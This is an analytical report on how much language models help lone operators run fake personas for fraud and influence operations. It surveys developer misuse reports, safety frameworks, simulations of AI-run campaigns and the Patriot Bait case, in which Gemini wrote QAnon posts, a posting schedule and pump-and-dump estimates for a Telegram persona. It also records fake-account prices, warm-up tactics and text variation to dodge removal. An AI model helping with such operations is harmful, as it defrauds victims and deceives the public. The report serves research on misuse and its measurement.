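# How much language model advice helps lone operators run fake personas for fraud and influence

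## How a one-person persona operation works and what counts as uplift

In a persona operation, someone runs an invented online identity and passes it off as a real person. This identity, or synthetic persona, has a name, a face, a history and a voice. Emily Hart is one example. Persona fraud aims to take money from people who believe the persona is real. An influence operation aims to change what people think or do while hiding who is behind the effort. Some operators do both with the same tools.

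People ran fake personas for fraud and influence before AI, but a lone operator can now hand much of the work to a general-purpose language model. A lone operator here means one person, perhaps with a helper or two, who has no organisation's staff or budget. The model can give strategic advice on whom to address, how to grow and how to earn money. It can also write the material, from posts and captions to one side of a long conversation. The question is how much better the operator does as a result, and which kind of help makes the difference.

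### The stages of an operation

Researchers often divide influence operations into planning, preparation and execution. *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) does so using DISARM, a standard catalogue of influence techniques. Fraud adds a final step, which is getting someone to pay. A lone operator has to choose an audience, invent a persona, make content, get people to see it, talk with those who respond, turn their attention into money or a changed opinion, and keep the accounts active.

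Strategic advice applies most naturally to choosing an audience. A model can compare groups by age, income, loneliness or political attitudes, and name the platforms where each group gathers. It usually lacks current data on what a platform is promoting or which followers have already paid a rival persona, so its advice is roughly what a well-read consultant would give without access to the client's accounts. Operators do not always want this advice. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a single person in Kenya had Claude, Anthropic's model, write political tweets in batches of 50. The operator supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude added volume and a natural tone.

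The operator next needs a persona. A language model is very good at writing a biography, a manner of speech and a plausible home town, and an image model can make the portrait. No model can give the persona a past on the platform. Operators buy the accounts on a market. The University of Cambridge tracks what sellers charge to get a fake account through text-message verification on more than 500 platforms, and Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives the average prices as eight US cents for Facebook, ten for X and Instagram, and eleven for TikTok. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the Cambridge researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial".

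A new account costs almost nothing, but one with months of ordinary behaviour behind it takes time to build or more money to buy, and AI shortens the wait only indirectly. For example, a commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters, which its makers built with Claude, had "warm-up" software that made each fake account look established before use. Claude helped with the software, but the accounts still took weeks to age.

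A model replaces the most labour in content generation. A lone operator in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh wrote a program that called Claude to generate fixed batches of 15 invented headlines, three full stories and 15 prompts for pictures. All of it was in Bengali and favoured the Awami League, a party out of power. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Claude made no images, so the operator probably used the picture prompts with another company's model.

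Distribution is harder, because no operator can make a recommendation system show a video to strangers. The Bangladeshi operator had a second script that scheduled YouTube videos well in advance, and a model can easily write such code, but scheduling a video doesn't bring it viewers. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index cites a NATO-affiliated study from 2022 and 2023 in which €10 bought 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. Fake viewers don't buy anything or vote, so they help only if they cause the platform to show the video to real people. Anthropic reports that most of the influence content it found drew little or no authentic engagement, although it also stopped several operations before they had time to find an audience.

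When people write back, a model can write the persona's side of the conversation with little or no human editing. This automated conversation now works at a scale that no lone typist could match. A China-based app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 personas on a network of dating apps, and in two weeks they talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio had employees, so its results don't show what one person can build. The case does show which tasks the model could not do, because the studio hired real people for them. These people, roughly one for every three AI personas, appeared on live video calls and followed users back on social media, so that suspicious users would see a human being.

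To turn attention into money, an operator needs a payment processor, a bank account or an app-store listing in somebody's name. A model can write the sales pitch and the checkout page but cannot easily pass an identity check. The dating studio sent payments to outside processors through an in-app browser, which it could hide while Apple or Google reviewed the apps. An influence operator needs none of these at this stage and only has to change how readers think or act.

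Last, the operator has to keep the accounts from being removed. In 2024 the NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, bought fake engagement to see how platforms would react. Most struggled to remove the fake accounts, though X had improved and removed half of those identified. A model can help an operator avoid removal by varying the text and taking out signs of machine writing, but it cannot bring back the followers of a banned account.

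### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is the difference between what an operator achieves with an AI model and what the same operator would achieve with the next best means. Most disputes about the size of uplift are about how much the operator would achieve with that alternative.

Uplift depends on what the operator would have done without the model. If they would never have started, everything they earn is uplift. If they would have used a search engine, they would have found much of the same advice in free guides, so the uplift is the time saved and the mistakes avoided. If they would have hired a freelancer to write the posts, the model's content generation mostly saves money. If they would have bought a course for strategic advice, the model's advice is worth the course fee plus any difference in quality. Such courses may soon teach the use of AI, as one influence operator in Anthropic's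 cases was building one. The operator might also have used another model, perhaps a weaker one, or an open-weight one that anybody can download and run where no company can ban them.

The choice of baseline can change the answer by an order of magnitude. An operator might clear $2,000 with a leading model, but would clear $1,800 with a free one and nothing unaided. The leading model's uplift is correctly given as either $2,000 compared with no model or $200 compared with the free one.

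AI developers have mostly picked baselines without modern AI. A footnote in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares misuse with a world "without generative AI". For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. These baselines are useful for measuring what the technology as a whole has changed, but poorly suited to measuring what one company would prevent by refusing to help, because an operator refused in 2026 can try another company's model. The Kenyan case suggests this, since Anthropic found it after OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on OpenAI's own service. Google does consider what other public models can already do at a later step, when it decides whether a model is safe to release.

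Anthropic's working definition of uplift is how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it. Its investigators look at speed, scale and depth. In a persona operation, speed would be the time from idea to working account, and scale would be the number of personas, posts or targets that one person can handle. Depth is the least precise of the three, but here it might mean work that the operator could not otherwise do, such as holding a conversation in a language they do not speak.

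This definition counts harm, whereas uplift as defined above counts what the operator achieves, and the two can differ. An operator who takes the same money from the same victims in a quarter of the hours has gained a great deal, but the victims have lost the same amount they would have lost anyway. Both definitions are also hard to apply because nobody observes the same operator working without the model, so Anthropic sees the prompts and has to estimate the rest.

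### What moves the income of a persona

A simple product shows where each kind of help enters:

income = people reached × share who follow × share of followers who pay × monthly revenue per payer × months before removal − costs

All the numbers in this example are invented. A persona reaches 200,000 people. Two per cent of them (4,000) follow it, and one per cent of those followers (40) pay $15 a month. The platform removes the account after four months, by which time the operator has received $2,400. After $400 in costs, the operator keeps $2,000. The table changes one factor at a time.

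| Change | Kind of help | Payers | Receipts | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40 | $2,400 | $2,000 |
| Better-chosen audience: 3% follow instead of 2% | Strategic advice | 60 | $3,600 | $3,200 |
| Higher price: $20 a month instead of $15 | Strategic advice | 40 | $3,200 | $2,800 |
| More posts: reach rises by a tenth | Content generation | 44 | $2,640 | $2,240 |
| No paid writer: costs fall to $100 | Content generation | 40 | $2,400 | $2,300 |
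| Constant chat: 2% of followers pay instead of 1% | Automated conversation | 80 | $4,800 | $4,400 |
| Earlier removal: two months instead of four | None | 40 | $1,200 | $800 |

Conversation has the largest effect in the table because the example assumes that it doubles its factor. Other invented numbers would put advice first, so the table should not be read as a ranking. The factors multiply, so a 50% rise in any of them raises receipts by 50%. The empirical question is how much each kind of help can raise its factor, and for whom. Advice may triple the follow rate for a novice who has picked a hopeless audience, but it may do nothing for an experienced operator.

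Costs are different because they are subtracted. An operator who spends $400 can save at most $400, however good the model gets. Saving the operator's own time can be worth more. Suppose the persona takes 60 hours a month and the operator earns $2,000 over four months. That is 240 hours of work at a little over $8 an hour. If a model cuts the work to 15 hours a month, the income stays the same and the hourly rate rises to about $33. The operator then has time to run three more personas, though that gain is lost if the platform removes all four together.

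Losing the account can outweigh every other gain. With both the better audience and the constant chat, the persona has 120 payers instead of 40. If the added activity gets the account banned after one month, receipts are $1,800 and income is $1,400, less than the operator made without help.

The formula assumes that every payer arrives on the first day and stays to the end. It fits subscriptions better than romance fraud, where one victim may hand over a large sum at once. In that case, revenue per payer far outweighs the other terms, and a few long conversations matter more than reaching many people.

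### From money to opinion

For an influence operation the parallel product is:

people changed = people reached × share whose view could still move × share of those whose view does move × share of the changes that last until the decision

If half of the invented reach of 200,000 people do not already agree with the operation's message, one per cent of that half change their minds, and half of those changes last until polling day, the operation has changed the minds of 500 people. If all 500 switch their vote from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two closes by 1,000 votes. That would not change the winner of an election with a margin of 20,000 votes.

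The fraudster with the same reach can succeed far more easily. Each payer in the example brings in $60 over four months, so seven payers, about one in every 29,000 people reached, cover the costs, and any further payers bring profit. Fraud earns money from each victim, while a campaign to change the result of an election or referendum succeeds only if it shifts enough votes to cross a threshold. Fraud also gains from self-selection, since the most trusting people respond on their own. In politics, self-selection works against the operator, because the people most likely to follow a partisan persona tend to agree with it already.

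A campaign can also reach many people without persuading them, so reach and persuasion need separate terms. Buitrago López and colleagues simulated a social network of 1,000 AI-driven users and varied the share of accounts that an attacker controlled. When the attacker's accounts introduced a new narrative, they reached more than 80% of the other users only once they made up 30% of the network, and a lone operator on a real platform will never control a share close to that. When they amplified a narrative that was already popular, they typically reached over 80% even with a small share of the accounts, but they added little to beliefs that were rising anyway. The study is useful for distinguishing reach from persuasion, but the sizes of its effects are weak evidence about people, because the audience was a language model answering in character and each strategy had its own topic.

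Some influence operations don't need a large audience. A single actor working for officials of the United Arab Emirates used Claude to ghost-write testimony for a session of the UN Human Rights Council, where the audience that matters is small. Other operators need to persuade only a client. The Kenyan operator used the same workflow to promote retail brands, and Anthropic notes that agencies in Kenya commonly pay local influencers for this sort of work. The tweets were in the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, but an operator can be paid even when posts spread that little.

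### What "meaningful" could mean

People who disagree about whether AI gives lone operators meaningful uplift are often using the word in different senses.

Uplift can mean a measurable gain. For example, an experimenter might compare operators with and without a model and find that those with the model earn 15% more, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This sense of uplift is the easiest to test but also the weakest, since a real gain may still be small.

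Uplift can mean a gain that changes who takes part. With a model's help, someone who cannot write English, draw a face or code an upload script may be able to run a persona for the first time. The average operator might then do worse than before because more of them are beginners, even though those beginners could not have run a persona without the model. A study limited to experienced fraudsters would miss this effect.

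Uplift can also mean a gain that changes total harm, which a gain in either of the other two senses does not guarantee. If a thousand newcomers each take the example's $2,400 from people whom no one else would have defrauded, victims lose an extra $2.4 million, but if the newcomers merely take victims from existing operators, the total barely changes. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about victims, which operators' earnings don't provide.

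### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat persuasion

Both companies publish frameworks that specify in advance which model capabilities would require extra safeguards. These frameworks address very large harms.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a scale for persuasion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes its "Critical" level, which required content strong enough to convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that a risk OpenAI tracks should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI left persuasion to its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal, and thezvi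 found the reasoning "entirely unpersuasive", though small frauds spread over months do fit the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion badly.

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations, among four systemic risks. It sets graded risk tiers for the other three but not for manipulation, because OpenAI regards its approach as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The severe harms it covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It would take over 400,000 personas like the invented one to cause $1 billion in losses, and they would not be a single incident.

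OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, mainly because of advances in hacking ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still applying the existing version on 1 September.

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, and version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps it with the label "exploratory". A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings over the course of interactions, in a way that could reasonably result in additional harm at severe scale. The framework also has lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe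 harm, but only in other areas, such as biological weapons. To study manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned people to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison group without AI, and measured their attitudes before and after.

That threshold fits automated conversation well, because the target of a chatting persona is interacting with the model, but it hardly fits strategic advice. When an operator asks the model which audience to court, the operator is the only person in the exchange and is not being manipulated. As the threshold is worded, a model could give excellent advice of this kind without coming any closer to meeting it.

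## The view that one person can now do the work of a team

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks deal with how far a model can change somebody's mind, but people who expect large uplift for lone operators usually begin with staffing. A convincing set of personas used to need writers who knew the audience, a designer, someone to run the servers and a manager to keep every account on message. One person could do perhaps two of these jobs well, and only for so many hours a day. A general-purpose model does all of them passably, at any hour, for very little money. On this view, labour and skill separated organisations from individuals, and models now supply both.

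### The labour gap

Anthropic made the boldest statement of this view in September 2026, when it wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced, state-sponsored operations and individuals. It was writing about hacking, and it had good evidence for the claim in that field. In one case, a single person broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a searchable database of people linked to a political movement, partly from records stolen in the same campaign.

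The claim may not carry over to personas. A hacker who breaks into a system gets its data, and with more labour can try more systems. A persona earns nothing until strangers follow it, believe it and pay, and posting more may not persuade them to. Anthropic makes a more modest claim about influence operations. It found that Claude let people with few resources work "at a scale well beyond what they could accomplish alone", though most of the content reached no real audience.

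Anthropic's account of the economics is more useful here, though it is also about hacking. AI lowers the labour and skill that each campaign needs while "leaving potential payoffs largely unchanged", so marginal targets become worth attacking. The same reasoning applies to the invented persona in the previous section, which takes in $600 a month, has $100 in expenses and needs 60 hours of work. An operator who values their time at $12 an hour loses $220 a month on it. If a model cuts the work to 15 hours, the operator gains $320 a month.

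Victims pay no more in the second case, but an operation that wasn't worth running now is, so more people will start one. This is the best argument for large uplift, because it holds even if AI posts are no better than human ones. It does assume that the $600 will still be there after others make the same calculation and start their own operations.

Anthropic also noticed that the hackers still chose the targets, decided how to make money from what they stole and reviewed the results themselves. If persona operators behave the same way, they get labour and technical skill from the model, but little strategic advice.

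### Personas on a laptop

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, tested whether a person with no staff and no account at an AI company could produce the writing for fake personas. He used four small models that run on a powerful laptop, including the one that Google builds into its Chrome browser. He wrote eight personas as short lists of traits. One was far right, aggressive and sarcastic, and another was moderate, empathetic and motivational.

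Each persona replied to 180 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In half of the runs the model answered the original post, and in the other half it argued against the comment that had changed the poster's mind. Eight personas, 180 threads, four models and two kinds of reply gave 11,520 replies, and the models refused none of the requests.

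To score consistency, Olejnik had another language model read each reply and rate how well it matched the persona's style, tone and political stance, each from 1 to 5. The average of the three ratings was the reply's "persona fidelity". The median was between 4.1 and 4.3. Scores varied little between the four models that wrote the replies, but varied a lot with the design of the persona. Sarcastic and condescending personas scored about half a point lower when the judge could also see the thread they were replying to.

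Counter-arguments made the personas more extreme. The judge marked 42% to 64% of the far-left and far-right personas' direct replies as extreme, depending on the model, and 69% to 85% of their replies to a counter-argument.

These results make it very plausible that one person can produce political comments in a consistent voice for the price of electricity. They don't show that the comments work, because no human rated the replies and Olejnik did not test persuasion. Qwen3, which judged the replies, was also one of the four models that wrote them, but it gave its own the lowest marks, so favouritism doesn't seem to be the problem. The larger problem is that a model told to be sarcastic can fairly easily write something that a model will judge sarcastic.

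The experiment also treated each reply separately, so the models never had to keep track of earlier ones. Someone using a fake persona to take money from people over months has to keep details consistent, such as what the persona said about its divorce. The length of the replies was hard to control too. Olejnik asked for about 300 characters, but at most a quarter of any model's direct replies came within 20% of that.

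Olejnik (2025) still draws a strong conclusion in *AI Propaganda Factories*, a shorter piece for his university. He argues that "individuals operating from home" can run such systems, and that serious operators will prefer local models because companies that host models can monitor operators and shut them down. The operators in Anthropic's report used a hosted model anyway, many of them behind false identities. This is partly a selection effect, since Anthropic can only catch people who use Claude, but it suggests that many operators will give up secrecy for a better model.

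In the longer paper, Olejnik says a would-be operator still has to connect the model, the memory, the posting schedule and the accounts. In 2020 that work would have stopped most people who can't program, but a hosted model can now write the code.

### Coordination without a manager

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science in 2026, that models can manage a team's work as well as do it. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to how people respond, work across platforms and need little supervision. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues write that "a single adversary could operate thousands of AI personas".

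People take their opinions partly from what those around them seem to think, so a few hundred apparently unconnected accounts that agree with each other may persuade someone whom no single argument would. An operator can also use the accounts to try thousands of variations of a message, see which ones spread and drop the rest. One person couldn't do this by hand, and a paid team would do it slowly.

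Schroeder and colleagues contrast AI swarms with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts on Twitter in 2016. It had a paid staff, yet 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as an example of how cost and slow iteration limit human-run operations. But if a whole organisation produced no measurable change, one person who uses a model to match its output may produce none either. The swarm argument therefore depends on AI doing something the agency could not, such as adapting in real time. The paper calls its routes to harm "conditional claims".

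Two simulations have tested parts of this idea. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a small imitation of X, built at the University of Southern California, with 50 AI agents. Ten of them, the operators, were told to promote a candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign. In the first version, the operators knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they held a strategy meeting every five rounds, and a separate agent turned their proposals into a ranked plan.

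The share of the operators' reposts that went to fellow operators rose from 82% to 96% once they knew who their teammates were, and was 94% with meetings. This would mean that a lone operator's ten personas need a list of names but no manager. The result is a little less surprising because, according to the appendix, the prompt that named the teammates also contained "explicit instructions for coordination".

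Coordination mostly increased the operators' engagement with one another and had a smaller effect on ordinary agents. Ordinary agents reposted the average operator post 0.75 times when the operators knew only the goal, 1.02 times when they knew each other and 1.19 times when they held meetings. Their comments stayed at about a third of a comment per post, and the audience did not become more varied. The team ran each version three times with a single model, and later found consistent results with 500 agents. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, said that automated campaigns were "already technically possible" but noted that the study was only a simulation, as Ballon reported in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026).

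In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) worked at a much larger scale, simulating a platform with 10,000 ordinary users and adding 1,000 AI operators under an AI manager. The researchers set the goal and the limits. The AI agents then studied the population, invented narratives, set up their accounts, posted, measured progress and adjusted. One campaign tried to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another tried to lower trust in public institutions. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and compared each run with the same simulated population without the campaign.

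All three beliefs moved in the intended direction. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by about 0.13 more than they did without the campaign, and trust in institutions fell by 0.34 more.

In this simulation, when a user sees a relevant post, a judge model rates how persuasive it is and which side it favors. A fixed formula multiplies that rating by the user's trust in the source, the judge's confidence and a few other factors, and shifts the user's belief by the product. Real people can find a post irritating and move the other way, but the formula doesn't allow for that. Once the operators had reached about half of the users with posts favoring one side, the average belief was almost bound to move toward that side. The experiment shows that AI agents can carry a campaign through all its stages without a person choosing each action, but the size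 of the shift in belief comes from the simulation's settings.

The paper states that its results "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness". Olejnik makes a stronger claim in his blog post *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, where he writes that AI systems "can now operate the whole information campaign". Both statements can be true if operating a campaign means only carrying out its steps. The team ran the experiment on data-centre chips, so a lone operator would need better equipment than a laptop to copy it, as well as 1,000 accounts that a real platform had not yet removed.

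### The Patriot Bait case

The Patriot Bait case comes closer than simulations can to showing what happens when one real person adds AI to a real persona, because the operator ran the same channel for more than four years before he used AI on it. *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* (Trend Micro, May 2026) describes the case using the operator's working files, which he had accidentally left exposed online.

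The operator is a Russian speaker who works alone. On 6 February 2021, a month after the attack on the US Capitol, he opened a channel called American Patriot on the messaging app Telegram. Facebook and Twitter were then removing followers of QAnon, and many were moving to Telegram. QAnon is a conspiracy theory in which an anonymous insider, "Q", exposes a secret cabal through cryptic posts. The operator posed as a patriotic conservative with a military background. He referred to his subscribers by a Russian slang word for people who are easy to fool.

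For the first two years he mostly forwarded posts from two other channels, which promoted dubious cryptocurrency tokens. From January 2023 he posted links to ordinary news stories with a few QAnon catchphrases attached. In September 2025 he began to use AI, first for pictures and later for entire posts. By the time of the investigation the channel had about 17,000 subscribers.

He called his posting system Quantum Patriot. It passed news stories to Google's Gemini, which rewrote each one in the voice of an American veteran who claimed to have spotted a hidden plot behind it. For example, Gemini rewrote an NBC report about talks with Iran as a sign that the cabal was losing power. Gemini's safeguards did not stop him. He could approve the drafts himself or let the system publish them unread.

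On the first night, the system posted every 20 minutes without a break while he slept, and its English contained bits of Russian slang. He complained to Gemini, which wrote a posting schedule that followed American waking hours.

In April 2026 he added a chatbot that ran on another company's model. It posed as a terminal of the "Quantum Financial System", a secret new banking system that some QAnon believers expect to replace the current one. Users got three free questions a day and earned more, along with military-sounding ranks, by recruiting others. He was also promoting a token called HYPE and planned a pump-and-dump, in which the promoter talks up the price and then sells to the people who believed him. He asked Gemini how much one round of the pump-and-dump could earn once the chatbot had 5,000 active users.

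The operator's known takings are small. Trend Micro found from blockchain records that the HYPE scheme was disrupted before it made any meaningful return. The chatbot was broken when the researchers looked at it. In September 2025 the operator had also offered subscribers a fake cryptocurrency wallet that gave him control of their computers. He emptied the wallets of at least one victim, though Trend Micro doesn't estimate the loss in dollars. Outside the channel, he broke into 29 administrator accounts on business websites and into at least one company.

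#### How much of the audience came before the AI

Trend Micro describes how the operator used Gemini and then writes, "As a result, this low-skilled actor reached around 17,000 subscribers." That can't be right as stated, because the channel was four and a half years old before he used AI on it in September 2025. Trend Micro gives only one subscriber count, from the end of the period it describes, so readers can't compare growth before and after he started using AI. If people had joined at a constant rate, about 15,000 of the 17,000 would have subscribed before then. The true number could be higher, because many people moved to Telegram in 2021, or lower if the AI posts did unusually well.

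He also chose the audience and the story without help from Gemini or any other model. He was already forwarding posts about a coming financial reset in 2021, and New Lines Magazine found other scammers using the "quantum financial" story on the same believers.

#### What changed in output and hours

Trend Micro searched the channel's history for words connected with Russia and Ukraine and found 1,317 messages, or 6.4% of the total. That implies a total of roughly 20,600 messages, or about eleven a day over five years. He didn't have the AI for most of those years, so he was probably never short of posts, since forwarding and pasting links is quick. The AI posts were original, in fluent American English and in a consistent voice, which he might not have managed alone. When the system increased the volume to a rate of 72 posts a day, he treated it as a fault and had it fixed.

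The change in hours is easier to see. The logs cover one working session of nearly 16 hours, in which he and Gemini moved a server, tested a batch of probably stolen access keys and set up email tools. He spent roughly the last six hours on the channel's history and the posting system, which then ran while he slept. Trend Micro's follow-up, *Six Minutes to Compromise*, examined more than 200 session logs and found that he moved the control system for a network of hijacked computers in six minutes, doing 11% of the work himself. That figure is for server work and shouldn't be applied to the persona. Still, a man with modest skills was doing jobs that would once have needed a programmer and a system administrator, and he paid almost nothing for the help because he used stolen keys.

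#### Why the money was limited

Trend Micro concludes that AI "scales operations but does not necessarily guarantee large-scale success", and suggests that his audience was warier of cryptocurrency than others might be. He also launched the chatbot only weeks before the report came out, and the token scheme never ran its course, so the case is weak evidence that AI personas can't make money.

The case is better evidence of which tasks the model helped with. Gemini made the posts easier to write and the servers easier to run, but difficulty with those tasks hadn't been what kept subscribers from paying. The chatbot was the only new part that could have brought in more people and kept them talking, and it didn't work. The operator's one known success against a wallet owner may have owed little to the persona's new prose, since the fake wallet was an ordinary remote-access program under another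 name, and he posted it at the start of the AI period.

Trend Micro sells security products, and its report ends by recommending one. The company has a commercial reason to make a lone criminal with a chatbot look formidable, so claims such as "team-scale work within reach of a solo operator" deserve some caution. Its admission that the criminal made little money is more believable because it doesn't help sell those products.

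### What this view would have to show

The case that one person can now do the work of a team is strong when judged by the amount of work done. A lone operator can now produce the posts, code and coordination that used to take several people. But to show that language models greatly help with persona fraud or influence, supporters of this view need to show that the extra work brings in more followers or money, or changes more opinions, than the same person would have managed without them.

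The missing figures for Patriot Bait are its monthly subscriber counts and takings before and after September 2025, and the same figures for similar channels whose owners kept pasting links. The comparison is needed because news alone can change these figures. The channel's busiest day in its link-posting years was in July 2025, when the operator posted a mass of Epstein files. An analyst who looked only at this channel could easily mistake a surge caused by a scandal for the effect of a model.

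The economic version of the argument predicts more operators rather than richer ones, so it needs different evidence. If it is right, investigators should be finding more and more one-person operations that earn money in niches where nobody could previously afford to run a persona. Counting new accounts would not be enough, since most of them may earn nothing.

A fair count would also include what the operator did with the time he saved. Gemini freed up hours for the Patriot Bait operator, who was also using it to break into online shops and plan a telephone fraud against elderly people in the United States and Canada. If AI helped him do more harm, much of that harm may not appear in the channel's figures.

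## The view that AI makes old methods cheaper and attention stays scarce

People who expect small uplift are not surprised that the Patriot Bait operator made very little money from his automated posts. They accept that AI makes fake personas cheaper to run, but doubt that a shortage of posts ever held operators back.

### New tools for an old job

Ben Nimmo, who investigates misuse at OpenAI, has defended this view since 2024. He told reporters in October 2025 that operators had "new tools to do the same old job", as Scripps News reported in *‘Evolution, not revolution’*. A Chinese influence operation, for example, might now generate posts that people used to write by hand. His colleague Michael Flossman said every case OpenAI had disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities".

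Nimmo's main reason is distribution. He told EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project on foreign disinformation, that a model can write a convincing article, but without a distribution network "it reaches no one". He also thinks that AI adds new mistakes as it removes old ones. A Russian operation that OpenAI calls Bad Grammar used ChatGPT to write natural English for its personas, then accidentally published the model's refusal to write as "Ethan Goldstein, a 57-year-old Jew". This second argument is weaker now, because an operator can easily have another model check each post before publishing it.

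OpenAI's investigators take the same view of fraud. Most of the scammers OpenAI caught fitted AI into methods they already had, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI scam operations*. Jack Stubbs, its lead scams investigator, said in Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data* that the most common misuse was "basic translation work". Scammers translate a victim's message and then ask for help with the reply.

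But AI can still provide large uplift with an old method. Translation isn't new, but a scammer who can now write in ten more languages has far more possible victims.

Nimmo said in Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how operators use any one company's models, because operators use several companies' models. He also warned, in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, that operations that fail for years "can suddenly break out if nobody's looking for them". Nimmo works for OpenAI, which sells the tools and has a commercial reason to present misuse as marginal.

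### Why more false content may change little

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) explained in more detail why cheap content might not matter. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, they argued that people were too worried about AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation. Simon and Altay (2025) updated the argument for elections in democracies in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*.

Simon and Altay begin with quantity, and assume for the sake of argument that people use AI only to produce falsehoods. Those falsehoods still have to reach people, hold their attention and persuade them. They think most fail at the first step. Voters already get more political messages than they can read, and most people rely on a few news sources they trust.

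People who consume a lot of false content usually go looking for it. Someone who distrusts vaccines searches for websites that agree, and finds plenty. Extra supply can have an effect only where there is "an unmet demand or a limited supply", and Simon and Altay see neither in politics. For an influence operation, a model can fill the persona's feed, but it doesn't raise the number of people reached or the share whose view could still change.

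They concede that AI probably improves liars' content more than newsrooms', because newsrooms have reputations to protect. But liars rarely need good fakes. A real photograph with a false caption is often enough, and anyone who wanted something better could already use Photoshop. Readers also care about the source. A poor phone video shared by the BBC will convince more people than a sharp one from a stranger, and AI can do little to make a stranger seem more trustworthy.

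The 2024 elections provide some evidence for this view. Meta reported that AI produced less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around those elections. In India, researchers examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. Counts like these include fake pictures more reliably than AI-written text, which is hard to recognise and makes up most of what a persona produces.

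Simon and Altay think tailoring messages adds little, because the sender needs fresh data about each person and AI doesn't reduce what platforms charge to reach them. Campaigns have also been slow to use such tools. They cite research on American campaigns in which strategists often overrode data models' recommendations and followed their gut feeling. A lone operator has no colleagues to persuade, but may also ignore a model's advice.

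Even a message that reaches its audience will probably change little. Simon and Altay point to an experiment that showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect.

#### What changed between 2023 and 2025

In 2023 the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* called the idea that AI would make content more persuasive "so far unproven". By 2025 Simon and Altay, two of its three authors, accepted that language models are persuasive. They cite experiments in which talking with a model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories or their prejudice against migrants.

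This shifted the emphasis of their argument from persuasion to exposure. The participants in those experiments were paid to talk to a model, and nobody knows how many people would do so unpaid. Simon and Altay also address three newer worries: chatbots as a source of news, general doubt about what is real, and close relationships with AI. They think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections so far, but not subtle ones.

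### The Russian accounts of 2016

The best evidence that a large output can have little influence comes from before generative AI. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,496 Americans who let researchers link their survey answers to their Twitter accounts. The polling company YouGov questioned them three times between April and October 2016, and asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers also collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed, and picked out those from accounts that Twitter later identified as Russian.

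In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's feed had about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. That average is misleading because 10% of respondents received 98% of the Russian posts, and the median respondent received none. Self-described strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did, so the Russian posts mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

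Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their minds more. They compared each person's views on eight issues, such as the border wall with Mexico, at the start and end of the campaign. They also compared how far apart each person thought the candidates were. They found no meaningful relationship. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small.

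They found no clear effect on votes either. Their best estimate is that exposure lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the study can't rule out one that would matter in a very close state, since the top of that range is about the size of Trump's margin in Wisconsin.

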